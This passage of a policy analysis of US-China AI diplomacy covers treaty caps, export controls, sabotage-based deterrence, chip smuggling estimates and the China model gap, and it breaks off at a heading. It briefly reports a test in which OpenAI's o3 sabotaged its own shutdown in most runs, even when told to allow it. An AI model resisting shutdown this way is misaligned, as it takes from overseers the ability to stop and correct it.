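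Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies would move money and staff to the later stages of training. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on its own index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

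A treaty could limit both training compute and perplexity. MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so its compute cap would cover that work, which a perplexity limit misses. The perplexity limit would catch more efficient pretraining. Neither would count the compute a finished model uses to work through an answer, which can also improve results. The objection is therefore strong against a single number fixed for ten years, but weaker against limits that governments can revise every few months. Revisable limits would gain some time, though much less than the decades MIRI wants.

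### What advocates would do with the chip controls

Scher and colleagues would keep export controls but change which countries they target. China, now the main target, would be a founding member of the treaty, and sales of AI chips between members would get a presumption of approval as long as the joint technical body could track the chips. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The controls would become the main reason for other countries to join and the first barrier against any that refused.

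Other advocates see the controls as leverage over China itself. Salib would threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown, and the obvious reward for agreeing would be to relax the existing controls. Scholars at Fudan University, who call chips the test of both sides' sincerity, would presumably expect such an offer. But chips already delivered would keep working if China later broke its promise. Washington could reduce that risk by selling only to data centres under inspection, so that China would have to expel the inspectors before it could misuse the chips openly.

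Washington can't make full use of the controls as both a bargaining chip and a means of enforcement. If it traded them all away, it would have nothing left to withhold from outsiders or from a member that cheated. The Center for American Progress avoids the choice. None of its five results would relax the controls, and it advises both sides not to spend the talks arguing about them. That may be sensible for a first meeting, but it gives Beijing little reason to accept anything more demanding than a hotline.

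### Would a limit freeze the American lead?

A ceiling that is the same for everyone erodes the leader's advantage, so China could have reason to accept one while it is behind, although critics of a treaty say it never would. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries agree to stop at the level of the best one. American developers would stop at once, and Chinese developers would catch up six months later. The ceiling in MIRI's draft is far lower, and DeepSeek had passed it before the draft appeared, so both countries could train new models up to the same limit immediately. Scher and colleagues list among the disadvantages of their treaty that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead".

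The United States would keep some advantages under an agreement. Companies could keep using the powerful models they had already trained, and the United States has more chips to run them on. China might demand access to those models, or more chips, before signing.

The objection is much stronger when a slowdown comes with chip controls, because China might then lack the computing power to reach the ceiling. Amodei's September proposal had this problem. OpenAI's rising limits could also preserve a lead if each company moved up as soon as it had demonstrated its own safeguards, since the richest companies would probably do that first. Raising the limit for everyone at the same time would avoid this.

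Washington would therefore give up more than Beijing at first under a common ceiling, and American consent may be harder to get than Chinese consent. The Center for American Progress finds some hope in Bessent's remark about a pause, because he gave China's refusal as the reason for not pausing, but it acknowledges that he might say no even if China agreed.

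## The case against a treaty: small practical steps, or deterrence

Opponents of a binding limit on frontier AI disagree about what to do instead. Some want the United States to deny China the means to compete, or at least to sign no agreement. Others want the two governments to share technical knowledge without bargaining over it. Advocates of deterrence expect countries to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

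### The case against any arms control

The bluntest case comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapon. Arms control works by counting things and capping them. But the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. Countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and the paper says none of these suits a ceiling. (A note at the end discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.)

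Their political argument would apply even if AI were easy to count. They think the United States and China want incompatible world orders, so Beijing will join an agreement only if it expects to come out ahead. They also argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Like other critics of Beijing, they add that slowing AI development everywhere would help the country that is behind, even if that country complied.

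Dodge and Hochberg would instead cut off China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from chips, cloud access, software and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and want America to move "as quickly as possible" during that time.

The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because this policy also requires Washington to keep track of chips, including those "already in the wild". If officials can do that, a treaty could cap chips too. The real difference is access, because a treaty would require officials to detect what happens inside Chinese data centres, rather than the sales covered by export controls, which are usually made by American or allied companies.

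The paper also proposes little that would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, but denying chips to China would not make an American model easier to control.

Better inspection technology alone would probably not persuade them, since they expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement it signs. They would presumably need to see China keep an agreement even when doing so put it at a disadvantage, for example by halting one of its leading models after a failed safety test.

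### Talk, but don't sign

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a week before the May summit in Beijing, is friendlier to diplomacy. It supports a hotline, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, but opposes enforceable limits. A treaty can hurt the country that keeps it if its rival leaves, as Japan left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, or stays in and cheats secretly, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons.

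R Street thinks AI invites both, because violations would be cheap and hard to detect. It argues that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and that a research programme that breaks the rules looks much like one that follows them. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," it concludes. The objection about parameters doesn't apply to the main proposals, since Scher and colleagues would cap training operations and chips, though better algorithms make even those measures less stable than tonnage.

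R Street also worries that talks will drift toward binding commitments. It objects to the US Treasury leading them, because finance officials might negotiate commitments that look good at a summit. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* favors roughly this kind of expansion, from easy information sharing to "genuine technical and political cooperation". The two would support much the same first meeting but disagree about how far later talks should go.

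R Street's objections are mainly practical, so evidence could answer them. It would have to show that some measure tracks what models can do, and that inspections reliably catch a secret project before the cheater gains much from it.

President Trump also accepts talks and rejects global rules, though he has given less of an argument. At the United Nations in September he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated the message to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on one word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes the word as "robust".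 The difference matters because opposing "globalist" regulation would still allow strict American rules, or even a deal with China alone, while opposing "robust" regulation would rule out both.

Trump has not said what would change his mind. His administration has shifted its position most after seeing a specific danger, as it did with Mythos's hacking abilities. A serious incident would probably change his position more than a better inspection method would.

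### Exchanges without concessions

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, proposes talks without negotiation. Each government would adopt tests and safeguards because they were useful at home, regardless of what the other did, and would tell the other what it had learned. The paper's model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already wanted the policy for its own reasons.

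This largely avoids the problem of cheating. If Beijing tests whether models can help people make biological weapons because it fears terrorists, it has no reason to stop when Washington isn't looking. If it stops anyway, the United States has given up nothing in exchange for the testing.

MacCarthy and Schonander would begin the talks with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures such as hallucinations or faulty code in critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these dangers and how they keep models inside safe environments. The talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models, and Washington would not use them to press China to give up open-weight models.

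Politicians who want tighter chip controls can also support talks that leave those controls out. In theory, leaving them out also means that a quarrel over chips need not stop the safety work. In an early test in November, Xi still discussed AI with Trump soon after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips, though the planned technical exchange may not have happened.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' military maritime talks, which began in 1998. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for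 Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" early.

It is less clear who should do the talking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test models are not the people who make policy. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot block a model's release. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China's closest equivalent is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

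Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce several technical channels and a few narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

### What small steps could prevent

A near miss this spring shows both the value and the limits of these steps. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot's report wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report, saw that it was baseless and got the operation cancelled. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN.

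Better methods for testing reliability, which Brookings wants the two governments to share, could make errors like this rarer. A careful person inside the American system prevented the boarding. A direct line to Beijing probably would not have, because the Americans would have had to warn China about a secret operation while they still believed the report. If they had boarded the ship, though, the line could have helped them explain the mistake before China retaliated.

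Shared tests could also help both countries keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, which neither side has much reason to oppose. Cyber tests will be the hardest to share. The American benchmark is classified, and Asia Society explains that publishing its thresholds could reveal how the government attacks and defends networks. Chinese researchers also say they can't assess a model properly without access to it, and US officials tend to hear that as a request for American technology. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with. The US nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024.

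Under the Brookings plan, neither government's actions depend on the other's. That is the plan's main strength but also its main weakness, because the talks can produce only measures that each government would be willing to take alone. They can't slow a race in which each country would stop only if the other did. A shared test might show that a new model was dangerous, but its developer would still worry about a competitor releasing one first.

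MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and limits on releases later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The best evidence of trust would be that a government promptly reported an embarrassing incident of its own, and that technical meetings continued through the next crisis over Taiwan. MacCarthy and Schonander may have been slightly too cautious. In July they thought the next phase of talks could not deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. By September the governments had agreed on the incident channel, though without red lines.

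### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument for deterrence and answers its critics. It argues that a country that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated even a nuclear deterrent. If that country lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. The rivals could not rely on promises, so they would threaten to disrupt the project before it succeeded, perhaps by corrupting a training run and, if that failed, by attacking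 the data centre. A government that expected this would hesitate to make an open bid for dominance.

Under MAIM, countries threaten to act first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. They don't expect MAIM to last forever, but hope it will hold for some years until countries can build a more stable system with verification.

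#### Can rivals see enough?

A country has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks both sides would often get this wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or it might miss a real breakthrough.

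Arnold also worries about pre-emption. If each side thinks the other may attack as it nears superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first. The spying needed for deterrence could make this worse, since a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine of early sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous. A government that only wants to keep up can respond to a misleading report by buying more chips, but one committed to sabotage might attack.

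#### Is the threat credible?

The attacker needs both the ability and the will to carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that past sabotage has usually happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to get in.

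Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But companies have good commercial and legal reasons to ignore that advice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies made their systems very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable".

In a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a believable threat would deter anyone. A country that stops its project loses it, and so does a country whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A simple model makes the point. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that sabotage works, and c any extra harm that successful sabotage does beyond ending the project. If stopping is worth zero, racing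 pays when

(1 − p) × V > p × c

With V at 100 and p at 90 percent, racing is worthwhile unless c is greater than about 11. If sabotage does no extra harm, racing is worthwhile at any p below 100 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could escalate in steps. The racing country would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. In the model, this raises c, which should strengthen the deterrent, but by making a wider conflict more likely. They also argue that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a determined racer. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, since it expects deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it for good.

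#### Where is the red line?

Critics say MAIM does not specify what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty in the previous section, objects that this stage could last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it lasts months to years.

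The line has since become harder to draw. Agents can already do part of the research at OpenAI, so a company could approach full autonomy gradually, without an obvious moment when it crosses the line. An intelligence agency would have to judge how much of a rival laboratory's work humans were still doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is fine. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But vague threats work better when both sides can at least agree on what happened, and a training run inside a private building is much harder to observe than a blackout.

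Sabotage is also difficult to use as a signal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that victims could tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage disrupts a project whoever carries it out. But they also propose early, limited sabotage as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who sent the warning. A company might even mistake the sabotage for a software bug.

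Supporters of MAIM are the most open to a later treaty among those who reject one now. Hendrycks and Khoja list chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among the measures that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. They object to a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. If inspections could detect a forbidden project in time for others to stop it, they would support an agreement, but would keep the threat of sabotage in case a member cheated.

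## How much have the controls slowed China?

People who want to withhold chips from China, sell them or bargain with them all assume that the supply of chips affects how fast China's AI improves. China clearly has far less computing power than the United States, but it is harder to say how much of the shortage comes from the controls. Despite the shortage, Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

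### What China can make

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. An H200 also counts as one because it does arithmetic at the same speed. A B200 counts as about 2.3.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips average about 0.6 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, for a total of 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to make about 5.9 million chips averaging 3.9 H100e, for a total of 23 million. Huawei's total is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's uncertainty range.

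Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's output. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for production at SMIC and also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese-made AI compute, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100e. The American total would also be higher than Nvidia's alone, since Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips too.

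One limit is fabrication yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70 percent of them work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Its 2026 flagship, the 950, has two of about 400. On Epoch's assumption, that change would raise the yield per piece from 18 to 35 percent. It also leaves less room for circuits, which is part of the reason the 950 is only about half as fast as an H100.

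Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the US controls on it took effect. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year, and its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how few chips rely on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
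| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though Chinese memory production is growing quickly. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about threefold to ninefold. Huawei's main problem by then would be the slowness of its chips.

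Forecasts of Chinese output have been wrong before. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected Huawei to be able to make "millions of chips this year", well above Epoch's later estimate of 800,000. But SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that memory would be the bottleneck in 2026. The gap Epoch estimates is also so large that Huawei would still be far behind even if the estimate were off by a factor of three.

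The H100e figures probably overstate the useful computing power of Huawei's chips, because they are based on rated speed and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

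Epoch reached that number in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

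The detection rate matters most and is mostly a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's range for it is 10 to 80 percent. Other estimates of the total are similar to Epoch's, including ChinaTalk's of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected its figure from a CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

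The highest prominent figure comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This excludes the slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An older SemiAnalysis article equates 10 gigawatts of computing equipment with 7.3 million H100s, or about 1.37 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server. At that rate,

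1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.37 kW ≈ 1.1 million H100s

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a maximum of 1.5 million chips, which implies 1 kilowatt per chip. If the chips were all Blackwells, at about 1.8 kilowatts each, there would be only 830,000, but they would be equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore near or above the top of Epoch's range. It also covers most of another year, so both estimates could be right. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

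Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026, averaging $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about the price of an eight-chip AI server. If every unit were such a server at $400,000, the shipments would contain about 220,000 chips. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, so these data can show that something is wrong but not how many chips were smuggled.

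### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was generally legal until November's remote-access rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie thinks the companies preferred that region to the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

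Nobody has published a reliable count of these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the US government was still mapping them in August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) calculates that, hypothetically, renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

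ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total computing power at about 2.7 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies use through Western cloud providers. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated, with a good deal of guesswork, that China's AI workloads needed 2.8 million. If Grunewald's share applies to the 2.7 million total, more than a million H100e would come from smuggling and rentals, more than Huawei will make this year.

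Rented chips are much easier to take away than smuggled ones. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

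### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. Between 2023 and November 2025 the Singapore company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences that Trump allowed, less than a third of the number Megaspeed reportedly imported.

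In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to audit Megaspeed. Nvidia found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but could not locate the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but has not said how many it found there.

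US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies smuggling. No court has ruled on the case, and the gap in the audit doesn't show where the missing chips went.

One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips is more concrete evidence of a leak, though a small one. Bloomberg traced it to a data centre in China linked to a former Megaspeed executive (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). The manufacturer, Gigabyte, replied that it had sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to Shanghai. If Gigabyte is right, the export was legal and the controls failed afterwards, when no one was checking on the rack.

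Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he later admitted, in an 11-hour interview with House committees, that some chips had ended up in China. In his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, Huang said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips" and had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said that Nvidia had developed a technology to help detect smuggling and had created the post of chief compliance officer.

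Jensen Huang's testimony does not establish what Nvidia knew or when. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the House committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness", which is a politician's judgement and not a legal finding. The Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia would be better evidence, and a Republican senator has demanded them.

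### Who catches the smugglers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for the job of enforcing these controls. For years it had one export control officer to check buyers across all of Southeast Asia. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and $235 million for 2026, which has to cover controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. Megaspeed alone bought Nvidia hardware worth nearly 20 times the 2026 budget. Asking Nvidia to audit Megaspeed saved BIS work, but it meant a seller was investigating its own customer.

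Prosecutors have become more active. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others over a scheme that allegedly diverted up to $2.5 billion of servers. They say $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, when all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred. Prosecutors also allege that the smugglers set up dummy servers to fool inspectors, so counting the servers in a warehouse may be weak evidence that none have been diverted.

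Most of these cases are still allegations. The head of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company that Nvidia had made an official partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. But a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, about 1 percent of the diverted chips that Epoch counted.

American prosecutions also have little effect on buyers in China, where selling the banned chips is legal. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that appear to show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' listed owner is a drone distributor that got them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Enforcement has increased, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says chips are still "slipping through the cracks". Two years of big cases might deter the large intermediaries,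 who have the most to lose, and leave the trade to smaller ones.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A gap in months usually means the time between the first American model reaching a certain score and the first Chinese model matching it. Using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reported an American lead of 2.7 percent on the Arena ranking in March, which is a gap in scores rather than time.

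These measures test different things. Arena records which answers users prefer, and most users don't ask questions hard enough to separate the top models. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks, including some that developers everywhere train for. Hacking into a system takes a long series of correct steps, so small differences in reliability matter more. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 50-step task 61 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would complete it only 22 percent of the time.

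American developers also restrict their models' hacking abilities, which probably makes them harder to copy. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos to only a few partners at first.

All the public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before its release, a Chinese model three months behind the public version is six months behind the American company. The comparisons that use open-weight models may also miss strong closed Chinese models. A three-month gap matters more when progress is fast, because the leader's models improve more in that time.

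### What distillation contributes

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 shows how well training one model on another's answers and reasoning can work. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters by large-scale reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, and it then solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. They trained another copy of the same model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by the much larger R1. This cost less, and the copy solved 73 percent.

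DeepSeek was distilling its own model in that experiment, which is uncontroversial. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), the total would be about 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. So distillation can't replace the expensive first stage of training, but it can save much of the trial and error in the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

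No published experiment shows how much larger the gap would be without distillation of American models. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Chinese developers have less to copy, which is consistent with distillation narrowing the gap elsewhere by several months. But other differences between hacking and other tasks could also explain this. Distillation can't easily put a developer ahead, since it mainly passes on what the stronger model can already do.

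### Why a large compute gap can produce a small model gap

Training compute has grown so fast that even a large disadvantage costs a developer only months. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A developer with R times less compute than the leader, but equally good methods, reaches the same level after

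delay in years = ln R ÷ ln 12

The delay is a little over three months with half the leader's compute, nearly seven months with a quarter, 11 months with a tenth, and about 16 months with a twenty-fifth. Raschka's and Epoch's gaps would therefore make sense if Chinese developers had between a quarter and half of the leader's effective compute for their best models. This is only a consistency check, since distillation and differences in skill also affect the gap.

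A fraction that large is plausible even though Huawei produces only one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia supplies the whole world, and developers use much of what they buy to serve customers. Chinese developers also have access to Nvidia chips they rented, obtained from smugglers or bought before the rules changed. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported in November that researchers had found signs that Blackwell chips were used for Chinese models, though this doesn't show whether the chips were in China or rented abroad.

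One very large training run needs only a small part of China's total computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed for 100 days performs about 3.4 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold for a frontier model. The cluster would make up less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China. Epoch AI found that China's computing power was spread across many developers and prone to defects, which makes the chips hard to bring together.

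The shortage should hurt more before and after a big training run, when a developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas and serve fewer users. Chinese developers can get around the limit on serving users by releasing open-weight models, which foreign companies can run on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread this way. If AI systems take over more of the research, though, research will depend more on chips, and a shortage will slow the next model more than it does now.

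#### How much of the shortage did the controls cause?

China would have less computing power than America even without the controls, because its companies spend less. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while five large American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. The controls cause some of that difference, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to build data centres.

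Nvidia's past sales allow a rough estimate of the effect. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies bought 20 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100e. If they could afford only 10 percent, they would get 2.3 million. China is actually adding about 1.1 million at home from its own chipmakers, 40,000 from legal H200s and, if smuggling continues at the rate Epoch estimated for 2025, another 480,000. The total of 1.6 million is 30 to 65 percent less than Nvidia alone might have supplied, though rentals would reduce the loss.

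Beijing caused part of the slowdown. By May Washington had approved sales of up to 750,000 Nvidia H200s, but only about 40,000 have arrived in China. The remaining chips, roughly 710,000, would have been equivalent to four-fifths of Huawei's output this year. Nvidia might have struggled to supply them all under BIS's conditions, but Chinese officials were also discouraging companies from buying them.

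The controls have probably greatly reduced the computing power inside China and delayed its best models by months rather than years. The effect on models is less certain, because nobody can observe how good Moonshot's Kimi models would be if the company could buy chips freely. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory seem to have worked better than the controls on chips. Smugglers can resell a server to anyone, but an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder to smuggle because it is the size of a bus, comes from one company and needs constant servicing.

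### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

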